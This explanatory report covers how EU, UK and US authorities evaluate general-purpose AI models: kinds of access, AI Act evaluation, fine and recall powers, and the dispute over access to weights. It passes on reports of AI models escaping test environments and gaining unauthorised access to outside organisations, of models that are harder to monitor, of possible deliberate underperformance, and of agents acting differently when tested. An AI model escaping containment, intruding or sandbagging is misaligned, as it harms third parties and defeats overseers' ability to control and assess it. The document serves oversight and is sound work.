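# Government evaluations of general-purpose AI models: access to source code and weights, and the appointment of independent experts

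## What is a government evaluation of an AI model, and what is there to inspect?

A government evaluation of an AI model is a test or inspection that a public authority carries out or commissions to find out what the model can do and whether the company responsible for it has followed the law. Evaluators may ask the model thousands of questions, try to get it to break its safety rules, examine its weights (the numbers inside it), or read the company's code and records. How much they can do depends on what the company agrees, or is legally required, to show them.

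These evaluations cover general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants. *Article 3* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's online text, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into many kinds of product. The definition excludes models still in research or prototyping, before they reach the market. Because the wording is open to interpretation, the Commission's guidelines add a rule of thumb. *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline* (2025), by the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, describes it: a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with a billion adjustable numbers on a large body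 of data takes roughly that much computation. Above 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times as many, the Commission presumes that the model carries systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the capabilities or reach of the most advanced models. The legal duties fall on the provider, the company or body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name.

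In the European Union, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises these providers and has had enforcement powers over them since 2 August 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute, a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests leading models before and after their release. It has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with developers and concentrates on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

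CAISI, which began as the AI Safety Institute, has been renamed again. Its page on NIST's website is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, and FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) described it in late October as "recently renamed". In September, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026). The body's assessments from earlier in the year carry the name CAISI.

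### Checking compliance and measuring danger

A public authority may evaluate a model to find out whether its provider obeys the law or how dangerous the model is. These are separate questions, because a provider can meet all its legal duties and still release a model that helps an intruder break into a hospital's computers. The AI Act treats them separately too. Under *Article 92*, in the European Commission's text, the AI Office may evaluate a model to assess compliance, if the information it has already requested from the provider is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks at EU level.

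The AI Office began checking compliance by sending providers formal requests for information. It sent the first ones on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by the lawyer Andreas Mätzler. A request can lead to an evaluation if the answers leave a question open. Copyright is a plausible case. A provider can describe its policy on protected works in a letter, but auditors may need the training data to judge whether the provider followed copyright law, as Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*.

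The clearest recent example of an evaluation of a model's dangers is a joint British and American test of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares Kimi K3 with other models on ExploitBench, which gives a model a software vulnerability and measures how often it can develop a complete, working attack. The result is a success rate with a margin of error, which is good evidence of what a hacker could do with the model but no evidence of whether Moonshot broke a rule.

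In Europe, providers of the most advanced models must themselves assess and mitigate systemic risks, as the European Commission notes in its guidance on enforcement. If an official test found a dangerous ability that the provider's own assessment had missed, the finding would also be relevant to the provider's compliance.

### Who carries out the evaluation

Civil servants do some of the testing themselves. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four specialists in a government building on Parliament Square in London trying to trick a chatbot into helping with a biological weapon. CAISI's staff also lead their own evaluations, but they get some of their tools from industry. For example, the government chose chemistry as the subject of DualChem, a set of 600 questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, and the company Scale AI built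 it under a research agreement with CAISI.

A state can also appoint outsiders to evaluate a model on its behalf. The Commission, for example, may appoint independent experts, including members of the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent AI specialists that supports the AI Office and can alert it to systemic risks. Panel members need a separate appointment to act as evaluators. The panel had recently held its first meeting when the Commission published *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

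External evaluators, by contrast, work by arrangement with the provider, which decides what they see and for how long. They include Apollo Research and METR, which test new models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, often before release. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apollo had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary code by which providers can show that they meet their duties under the AI Act, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. In another case, OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Such an assurance helps, but an evaluator cannot check it without seeing those results.

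The AI Office held a workshop on the qualifications and independence that these private evaluators should have, and published a report titled *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. In a separate *Call for participants*, the European Commission sought experts' views on embedded evaluation, in which outsiders work with a company's models, staff and documents much as its employees do.

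The British institute only partly fits this scheme. Its staff are civil servants, but they see unreleased models because companies agree to it, and they too had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Readers therefore can't tell how much evaluators saw just from knowing that a state body ran the test.

### What an inspector could ask for

A question typed into a chatbot passes through several parts of an AI product. It reaches the provider's computers through an app or through an API, an interface that lets outsiders send inputs to a model and receive outputs without having a copy of the model. There, the serving code (the software that runs the model for customers) adds a system prompt, which contains the provider's standing instructions on how the model should behave. In many products, a safety filter, often a separate, smaller model, checks the question for forbidden subjects.

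The question then goes into the model, which converts the text into numbers and passes them through many layers of arithmetic. The fixed numbers in that arithmetic are the weights, which are set during training. The temporary numbers it produces, which differ for every question, are the activations. The last layer produces a score for each possible next fragment of text. The serving code picks a fragment, appends it and runs the model again until the answer is complete. Many current models write out reasoning before the answer, and the provider may hide that reasoning from users. Another filter may check the answer before it is sent, and the provider's usage logs may record the whole exchange, including any tools the model called.

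An inspector could ask for something at each of these points, and the choice can matter a great deal. Suppose a chatbot declines a question about a dangerous pathogen. From the refusal alone, an inspector cannot tell whether the model lacks the knowledge, safety training taught it to decline, the system prompt rules out the subject, or a filter blocked the answer. The model's written reasoning can help show whether it is unable to answer or refusing to, as Charnock and colleagues explain. Evaluators can also ask for a "helpful-only" version of the model, one without the training that makes it decline harmful requests. If they can switch the filters off or test them separately, they can find out how much of the product's safety depends on the filters and how much on the model.

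Other evidence comes from the model's training. The training data are the text, images and other material used to set the model's weights. Casper and colleagues cite audits of widely used datasets that found previously unnoticed hateful material and images of child abuse. Providers may also keep checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, and evaluators can use these to see when an ability appeared.

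The source code consists of the serving code, the programs that filter and monitor the model, and the training code, which is the human-written software that turned the data into weights. People outside the field often confuse source code with weights. Someone who has the weights can run and alter the model without the code that produced it, while producing the model from the code would also require the data and a very large amount of computing power.

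An evaluator might also request documents, such as full reports of the company's internal tests, transcripts of attempts to break the safeguards, lists of known weaknesses and past incidents, and the rules on which employees may use the model and how. Casper and colleagues count technical help from the developer's staff as a form of access too. After an accident, the logs may be the most valuable item. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which proposes how to investigate failures of AI systems, includes in its list of evidence the prompts in use at the time and the record of each action that an AI agent took.

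### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

Evaluators use terms from software testing to describe their access to a model. Black-box access lets them see only the model's outputs, which is enough to run standard sets of questions and to try to provoke harmful answers. Grey-box access adds some internal values, such as the probability of each possible next word, so an evaluator can estimate how likely a harmful answer is without asking the same question hundreds of times. White-box access covers all the internals and the ability to retrain the model. With it, an evaluator can use the model's internal calculations to construct attacks, look for traces of particular knowledge in the activations, and test whether further training restores an ability that safety training had suppressed.

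Black-box testing can be informative. When Scale ran about 30 leading models through DualChem, they answered around half of the questions correctly, and the best model answered about 67% correctly. According to FedScoop, the models also answered most of the questions that they had flagged as potentially open to misuse. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on evidence in AI audits, argues that every auditor should have at least black-box access, because it yields concrete evidence about the system itself and the same test still works after the developer changes the model's design. A single harmful answer proves that a fault exists, but black-box testing cannot prove that a model has no faults, because nobody can try every possible input.

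Some companies publish their models' weights, which gives anyone with enough computing power white-box access without asking the company. CAISI has assessed several such models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, according to NIST's news pages. But the download does not include the company's usage logs or internal test reports, and it may not include the training data.

Researchers also define these terms differently. Casper and colleagues class retraining a model on the evaluator's own data as white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues class it as grey-box. Charnock and colleagues treat access to the helpful-only version as black-box because the evaluator still sees only outputs, although the public would never get to use such a model. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* classes usage logs and system prompts as grey-box material, and its typical black-box investigator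 is an outside regulator called in after the event.

Source code is the hardest item to classify, because papers disagree about whether white-box access includes it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* includes it. Casper and colleagues put it under "outside-the-box" access, a separate category that also covers documentation, training data and internal findings. Under their definition, an evaluator with white-box access could have all of a model's weights but none of its source code. A statement that evaluators had "white-box access" therefore may or may not mean that they had the source code. The access rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) don't use these labels and instead list each item by name, with separate entries for source code and model weights.

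## When may the European Commission evaluate a model, and what can follow?

An evaluation is one step in a longer procedure under the AI Act. The AI Office monitors providers and asks them questions. It may then test a model, and the Commission may afterwards demand changes or impose a fine. But the Commission can also fine a provider whose model it has never tested, and when it is investigating a systemic risk, it can test a model without first formally requesting information from the provider.

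According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 88 Enforcement of the Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, only the Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models, and it entrusts this work to the AI Office. The national authorities that supervise other AI products can ask the Commission to step in.

The EU has amended the AI Act since 2024 through a package called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the amendments line by line. The European Commission's online text of 27 July 2026, which marks the passages the package changed, shows no changes to the rules on evaluations, corrective measures and fines (Articles 92, 93 and 101).

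### Monitoring, alerts and requests for information

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as a first tool of choice for the AI Office. In these talks, the office and a provider discuss how the provider assesses and reduces risks. If the talks are not enough, the office may use its formal powers.

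Complaints can also prompt the Commission to act. A company that builds a product on someone else's model can complain if it believes the provider has broken Articles 53 to 55 of the Act, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). Those articles contain most of a provider's duties, from keeping technical documentation to reducing systemic risks. Mätzler notes that the AI Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers.

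The scientific panel can issue a "qualified alert", a formal warning with reasons. Under *Article 90*, in the European Commission's text, it may do so if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class, for example because a provider has failed to report it. A simple majority of the members must vote for the alert, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). The panel now has 60 members, so an alert needs at least 31 votes. An alert does not oblige the AI Office to evaluate the model. The office has two weeks to decide whether to take any action, according to Stieffatre's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*.

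The request for information is the mildest of the formal powers. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information* explains that the Commission can ask for the documentation providers must already keep, and for anything else it needs to assess compliance. The scientific panel can ask the Commission to send such a request on its behalf. Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose and the information required, according to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 91*. A provider that does not reply, or that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, risks a fine.

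The AI Office may also choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before it requests information, access to a model or corrective measures. Before a request for access, the dialogue covers the provider's internal tests, safeguards and other ways of reducing systemic risk. A provider that gives convincing answers might avoid an evaluation.

### Two grounds for an evaluation

The two grounds for an evaluation under Article 92, compliance and systemic risk, have different conditions. The AI Office may check any general-purpose model for compliance, but only if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It may investigate systemic risk only for models in the systemic-risk class, but it can do so even if that information is sufficient. Article 92 mentions a qualified alert from the scientific panel as a typical reason for such an investigation ("in particular"), but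 does not require one.

The difference affects how soon the office can start an evaluation. In a case about copyright, it has to ask for the provider's records first. But if researchers report that one of the most advanced models can break into hospital networks, the office can start an evaluation as soon as it has consulted the member states.

The Act does not define "insufficient", and a provider under investigation might well argue that its reply was sufficient because it answered every question in full. The Commission could respond that even a complete reply is insufficient if nobody can check it, for instance when a provider reports that its model failed a test on biological weapons but no outsider has repeated the test. The Commission's reading seems better, because under the provider's reading the Commission could evaluate only the models of providers that answer badly, and it can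 already fine those providers for their answers.

On either ground, the AI Office must first consult the AI Board, which consists of representatives of the member states and has no veto. The Board met on 18 November 2026 and is due to meet again in early March, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Article 92 does not require the consultation to take place at a meeting, so an urgent case need not wait for the next one.

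The Commission then sends the provider a request for access. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose and reasons, a deadline, and the fines for failing to provide access. The Commission can request as much access as the provider's own employees have, and it may appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation.

Neither Article 92 nor Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, which contains the detailed rules, requires the Commission to publish the findings of an evaluation. This is a weakness, because companies that build on a model need to know if it has failed an official test, and researchers need to read about a test to judge it. A full report might reveal trade secrets or describe a dangerous ability in usable detail, but the Commission could avoid most of that risk by publishing a summary.

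### Corrective measures

Under *Article 93*, the European Commission may request that a provider comply with its basic duties, such as those on documentation and copyright. If an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission may request steps to reduce that risk. It may also request that the provider restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

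Of these measures, only the steps to reduce a systemic risk explicitly depend on an evaluation. Article 93 requires only that a request for a restriction, withdrawal or recall be necessary and appropriate. As written, it would therefore allow the Commission to request the withdrawal of a model it had never tested. The Commission would probably struggle to defend that decision in court without technical evidence, so it has good reason to evaluate first.

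A withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also takes the model away from customers who already have it. If customers use the model through an API, the provider can do both by cutting off access. For a model with published weights, a recall would achieve much less, because the provider cannot retrieve copies people have downloaded.

A provider that fails to comply with a request under Article 93 can be fined. If, during a structured dialogue, the provider of a systemic-risk model offers commitments to reduce a risk, the Commission may make them binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action. Under Article 6 of its implementing regulation, the Commission can reopen closed proceedings if the provider breaks the commitments, if the provider's information was misleading, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly.

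### Fines and the provider's defence

In the European Commission's text, *Article 101* caps fines at 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for any provider with a turnover above €500 million, so one with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

The Commission may fine a provider that intentionally or negligently broke the Act's rules, failed to answer a request for information properly, did not carry out a requested measure, or did not give access to its model for an evaluation. The maximum fine is the same in each case, so a provider that expects a damaging result cannot assume that refusing access will lead to a smaller fine.

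Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 sets out the procedure. It came into force on 10 August 2026, according to *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, a web page by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of AI. Under Article 5, the Commission may open proceedings that can lead to a fine, and it may use its powers to investigate before it does so. It must then send its preliminary findings to the provider and give the provider a chance to respond.

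Article 7 of the European Commission's regulation gives the provider at least 21 days to reply in writing. That is short for a provider that wants to repeat a complicated test and check the Commission's results, but it can ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline. The Commission may ignore anything that arrives late. The reply may not exceed 50 pages of at most 4,700 characters each, excluding annexes that contain only evidence. The regulation does not provide for an oral hearing.

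The provider can ask to see the Commission's file to prepare its reply, but only after it has received the preliminary findings. Under Article 8, the provider gets the documents that the findings mention, with other parties' secrets blacked out. Only outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whom the provider has named in advance may see the rest of the file without redactions, and they may not share its contents with the provider. If any of them takes a job with the provider or a competitor during the investigation or in the three years after it, they must inform the Commission.

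These rules protect competitors and customers who have given evidence, but they can make it harder for the provider to defend itself, because the engineers who know the model best may be unable to read some of the evidence about it. Within a week of seeing the file, the outside advisers can ask for a version of a document that the provider's staff may read, but the Commission grants such requests only exceptionally. The right of access does not cover the internal documents of the Commission, the AI Board or the scientific panel.

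Article 9 deals with business secrets. The Commission can require the people and companies that supplied documents to mark what is confidential and to justify each claim. If they do not, it may treat the material as non-confidential. If it rejects a claim and intends to disclose the information, the owner has one week to object.

The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the conduct in question or, if the conduct continues, from the day it stops. Under Article 10, the five years restart each time the Commission requests information or access, issues an invitation to a structured dialogue, or opens proceedings. The total cannot exceed ten years, not counting time during which the Commission's decision is before the Court of Justice. Article 11 gives the Commission another five years to collect a fine once the decision is final. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or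 increase the fine.

### Interim measures

Article 5(3) is the most contestable provision of the implementing regulation. It allows the Commission to order interim measures before it has opened proceedings, and these may include keeping a model off the market. The case must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission also needs a *prima facie* finding of an infringement, meaning that the provider appears on first examination to have broken the law.

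Providers could object that this power goes beyond the AI Act. The Commission adopted the regulation under Articles 92(6) and 101(6) of the Act, which allow it to set detailed arrangements for evaluations, and procedural safeguards for proceedings that may end in a fine. An order to stop selling a model is hard to describe as either. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, contains a very similar power to order interim measures, but the legislature wrote that power into the law itself.

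In the Commission's favour, Article 93 already allows it to request a restriction or withdrawal without evaluating the model first, so Article 5(3) arguably adds only speed. Speed can matter because an AI agent that attacks computer systems can do its damage within hours, while the ordinary procedure for a fine allows three weeks for the provider's written reply alone. A power available only after full proceedings would be of little use in such a case.

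That is a good argument for having the power, but it does not show that the Commission could create it by an implementing regulation. Article 5(3) provides for orders rather than the requests provided for in Article 93. Enforcement is also incomplete, because Article 101 allows fines for failing to carry out a measure requested under Article 93 but does not mention interim measures. The Commission could still fine a provider that defied an interim measure for the underlying infringement. Article 5(3) also sets no limit on how long an interim measure may last, which a court might find hard to accept if the Commission kept a model off the market for months without opening proceedings.

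Providers do have some protection outside the implementing regulation. Where they need rights beyond those in the AI Act, the Act's preamble (reproduced in Springlex, 2024) gives them the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's market surveillance regulation. Article 18 allows a company at least ten working days to comment before an authority acts against it, except in urgent cases, which are also when the Commission would order interim measures.

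### Enforcement so far

The AI Office made its first requests for information on 24 August, under the title "Simple request for information". Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, found them less simple than the title suggests. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties to assess and reduce that risk. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the requests concerned security, external evaluation and how providers monitor the use of their models (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

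By then, the office faced a harder case in two incidents from the summer. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic reported that one of its Claude models had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 11 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order", according to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. Regnier added that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models.

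Both companies had given the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin, who cites Euronews. The news agency dpa-AFX also reported the requests in October, in *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The scientific panel held a special meeting about loss of control over AI models on 9 October, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*. The meeting was not in itself a qualified alert, which requires a vote.

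Business AM's *Europese Commissie vraagt Anthropic en OpenAI om uitleg over veiligheidsproblemen* (2026) reported that the Commission asked Anthropic and OpenAI for further explanation in November. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. Uuk writes that it also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. Written answers can establish the number of incidents fairly well, but they are weaker evidence of whether a model has become harder to monitor. The AI Office could test that itself in an evaluation.

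By early December 2026, the Commission had not opened an Article 92 evaluation of OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that it had "only sent requests for information" and reports that it was assessing the replies. The Commission is unlikely to have evaluated another provider's models earlier, since Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) calls these cases the first test of how it enforces the rules.

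Stanciuc also cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies, which it could open in December or January. The report appears to concern proceedings that can end in a fine, which the Commission can open with or without an evaluation. If the Commission finds the companies' replies insufficient, it will also have met the condition for a compliance evaluation. Its requests in October restarted the five-year limit, so it can impose a fine for the summer's incidents until at least October 2031.

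In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to follow up the requests for information with every available step, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They pointed out that the most demanding duties in the Act depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build up its capacity to verify those claims. More requests for information would not meet that concern, because the replies also come from the providers.

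### Unreleased models and older models

Both incidents happened during testing, and lawyers have questioned whether the AI Act covers them. Article 2(6), which Osborne Clarke reproduces, exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development work on any model before it reaches the market, except testing in real-world conditions. *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7 general purpose AI models* (gdpr.blog.hu, 2024) notes that the definition of a general-purpose AI model also excludes research models and prototypes. On this reading, a company has no duties for a model until it releases it, and the AI Office cannot demand to evaluate the model before then.

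But some duties clearly begin before release, which supports the Commission's side. For example, the Commission says a provider must notify it on learning that a model under development is one of the most advanced. Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

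The exemptions also have limits. Many companies use a new model internally before they release it, for example to write software, so research is no longer its only purpose. The preamble says the duties should not apply to a model its provider uses purely for internal processes, provided those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. This might not cover a model that writes much of the code for a public chatbot, or one that breaks into another organisation's computers and reads its customers' data.

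A company can hardly rely on an exemption for work before release if it was testing a model that it already sold in the EU. According to Cornelißen, the Commission has declined to comment on which model versions are available in the EU.

Under the wording of the Act, the Commission can reasonably hold a provider with models already on the market to account for how it manages the risks of developing its next one. The Commission has a weaker case for demanding access to evaluate that next model, because Article 92 covers only general-purpose AI models and the definition excludes those still in research. Until a court decides otherwise, the AI Office may have to wait for a model's release before it can insist on an evaluation.

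Providers that put a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to make it comply, according to *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, from SCAI, the Sorbonne's AI centre. Until then, the AI Office has little basis for evaluating such a model's compliance. It is less clear whether the office could evaluate one for systemic risk, since that ground does not depend on a breach of the rules. The leading companies have released newer models since August 2025, which had to comply from the day they were released. The delay matters more for older models that other companies have built into their products and still use.

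## What may the Commission demand to see?

Under Article 92(3) of the AI Act, the European Commission may request access to a model "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The provision does not mention weights or specify which other means are appropriate.

Article 2(2) of the European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 gives examples of what the Commission can ask for, such as access through an API, internal access, source code, weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state during use. The access may also match or exceed what the provider's employees have. The Commission can ask for things that aren't listed, and few evaluations will need everything that is.

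### What each kind of access means in practice

Evaluators with API access use a model much as a business customer does. Customers usually face limits, such as a cap on requests per minute or an automatic block on users who keep asking about nerve agents. Article 2(2) requires the provider to ensure that no technical or other constraint "materially" impedes the evaluation, so the provider would probably have to lift such limits for the evaluators.

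The regulation does not define "internal access". The term presumably covers systems that only staff can reach, such as the tools they use to test new versions of a model.

Source code lets evaluators read how a safety filter is supposed to work, in addition to observing what it blocks. The weights would give them white-box access, including the ability to retrain the model. Article 2 does not specify whether the Commission receives a copy of the weights. A decision could instead have evaluators work with the weights on the provider's computers, which would reduce the risk of theft.

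The hosting infrastructure is the computers and software that run the model for users. Evaluators might need access to it to check that customers get the version the provider documented, or to test how well the provider protects the weights from intruders.

"System state" is also undefined. It most naturally means whatever the system holds while it works on a task: the system prompt, the conversation so far, an AI agent's files and the model's activations. Evaluators who can modify these can run experiments. For example, they could remove every clue that a task is only a test, rerun the task and see whether the agent behaves differently.

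Employees' access varies between and within companies. The EU's Code of Practice asks providers to limit how many people can work directly with the weights of unreleased models. Because Article 2 refers to "all levels" of employee access, the Commission can ask for the same access as the most trusted engineers, even if most of their colleagues have much less.

### What the decision must specify

The Commission requests access by a formal decision. The decision must state the purpose, reasons and deadline, as Article 92(4) requires, and must also specify the technical means, tools, components and conditions of access. It may also set minimum performance requirements, including for latency (the delay before the model responds) and throughput (how much work the model does in a given time).

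These details can decide whether a test is feasible. Suppose evaluators want to ask 5,000 questions 20 times each, because a model's answers vary. The 100,000 answers would take almost seven days at ten a minute, but less than two hours at 1,000 a minute. Latency matters most for agents, which wait for the result of one step before taking the next. A task of 300 steps takes two and a half hours if each step takes 30 seconds, but ten minutes if each takes two seconds.

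The provider must give access without undue delay and by the deadline. The regulation sets no minimum period, but the Commission must take the provider's interests into account and can grant an extension.

The regulation also does not specify how long access must last. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written for the Future of Life Institute, Uuk (2026) recommended an extendable period that reflects the model's complexity and risk. The Commission did not adopt this recommendation, but it can include a period among the conditions in each decision.

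### What changed after the March draft

The Commission published a draft of the regulation on 12 March 2026 and took comments until 9 April. The draft's list of access types, which PPC Land (2026) quotes, is almost the same as the final regulation's.

The most important addition is the requirement that access be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, had asked for a stricter test, that access be "necessary and proportionate" to those objectives. Access can be appropriate without being the least intrusive way to answer a question, so the Commission kept more discretion than the association wanted.

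The difference may matter little in court. The preamble lists proportionality among the regulation's aims, and EU law requires Commission decisions to be proportionate in any case. In a note of November 2026, published in Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026), the Norwegian government also interprets Article 2 as requiring access to be proportionate to its purpose.

The rule on logging, the provider's automatic recording of what happens on its systems, changed less. The draft already allowed the Commission to have logging switched off only as far as necessary, according to PPC Land and Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. But the draft used the phrase "disable and remove" for logging measures, while the final text mentions only disabling them.

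The draft allowed access at all the levels granted to employees. The final July version is broader, adding that access "is not limited to" those levels. In a change that favours providers, if the Commission wants a continuous flow of data through an API, it may now invite the provider to propose other methods before it chooses one.

### Does the list go beyond the AI Act?

As with interim measures, the Commission cannot use an implementing regulation to give itself new powers. Two trade associations argued in April that the draft did so. One was BSA (2026), which represents software companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI. The other was the European branch of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA Europe), in its *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026). Most of their objections also apply to the final text.

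The objections to the Commission's list are weakest on source code. BSA wanted the Commission to delete source code from the list, arguing that access adds nothing useful and could expose company secrets to competitors. But Article 92(3) names source code, so the Commission could still have demanded it after deleting it from the list.

The Act does not mention weights, and BSA argues that evaluators don't need them. It points out that regulators expect providers to guard their weights, and warns that other governments with weaker security or hostile aims could follow the EU's example. It prefers controlled access through an API, joint testing, or a secure environment that leaves the weights with the provider.

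These are good reasons to be careful about how evaluators get access to the weights, but they do not show that the Act rules out such access. Article 92(3) gives the Commission access to "the general-purpose AI model concerned", and the weights are the central part of any model. It would be odd if the Commission could read the programs around the model but never examine the model itself. BSA's secure environment is compatible with Article 2, which does not require the provider to hand over a copy of the weights.

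CCIA Europe argued that API access should be the preferred method and that the Commission should treat access to models as a last resort. The wording of Article 92(3) only slightly supports this. The word "further" might suggest that APIs come first, but "or" leaves the Commission a choice.

CCIA Europe has a better argument in Article 78(2) of the Act. As quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78*, it lets authorities request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risk and exercising their powers, and requires them to protect the data and delete it once they no longer need it. If the Commission can answer its question through an API, it would struggle to show that it strictly needs the weights. But it need not run an API test first if it already knows that the test cannot answer the question.

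CCIA Europe complained that the draft implementing regulation disregarded Article 78(2) of the Act. That article binds the Commission anyway, because an implementing regulation cannot override the Act. The final version of the regulation expressly extends Article 78(2) to appointed experts.

BSA saw a conflict between employee-level access and Article 92(4), which requires each request to state its purpose and reasons. The list itself doesn't conflict with that requirement, since it only describes what the Commission may ask for. However, a decision that demanded everything on the list "to investigate systemic risk" would conflict with it, because the provider could not tell why the Commission needed, say, the source code. To satisfy Article 92(4), the Commission should give a reason for each kind of access it requests.

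AI & Partners objected, on more practical grounds, that a standard based on employee access depends on the provider. A company that lets most of its engineers work with the weights exposes more to the Commission than one that limits access to a few people. The association also complained that providers cannot contest the terms of access before they must comply. They can ask the EU courts to annul a decision, but it stays in force during the lawsuit unless the court suspends it. Evaluators could therefore see a provider's source code before the provider wins its case.

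BSA was worried about the word "modify" because Article 92 grants a power to evaluate, and evaluators who change a live model intervene in the provider's business. It proposed letting them only "inspect" the system's state. That would rule out many useful experiments, such as switching off a filter to see whether the model is safe without it. Evaluators can run such experiments on a separate copy without affecting customers. The final text does not require a separate copy, which is a flaw, but the Commission would rarely be able to show that changing the live service was appropriate to its objectives.

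Uuk welcomed the list because it gives legal certainty and makes long court battles over access less likely. Providers now know what to prepare for, but the list cannot settle whether the Commission had the power to write it. The first provider to receive a demand for its weights may well ask a court to decide.

Uuk also argues that the Commission needs access to weights and infrastructure to detect some systemic risks, and cites METR's evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model. METR warned that its tests might not reveal whether the model was deliberately underperforming. Uuk says METR needed to see the model's internal reasoning. This example supports deeper access, but not necessarily access to weights, because OpenAI could have shown METR the written part of that reasoning without giving it the weights.

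### Versions without safety measures

The Future of Life Institute wanted the regulation to also name versions of the model from before the provider added its safety measures, such as helpful-only versions. Uuk asked for access to both these versions and the finished product. The Commission did not add the earlier versions to the regulation.

The Commission can probably request versions with few or no safety measures anyway. The list is open-ended, and a provider's safety staff often use these versions in their own tests, so employee-level access would include them. The glossary of the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) also supports this reading, because it generally counts the most advanced of these versions as part of "the model" when dealing with systemic risk. The glossary applies only to the Code, so a court need not follow it when interpreting Article 92.

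It is less clear whether the Commission could make a provider build a version without safety training if none existed. Article 92 provides for access to a model, which is hard to read as a duty to train another one. Evaluators with access to the weights could instead try to remove the safety training themselves.

### Should the provider be able to watch?

Under Article 2(3), the Commission may require a provider to disable logging that could track or record the Commission's access, but only to the extent necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation.

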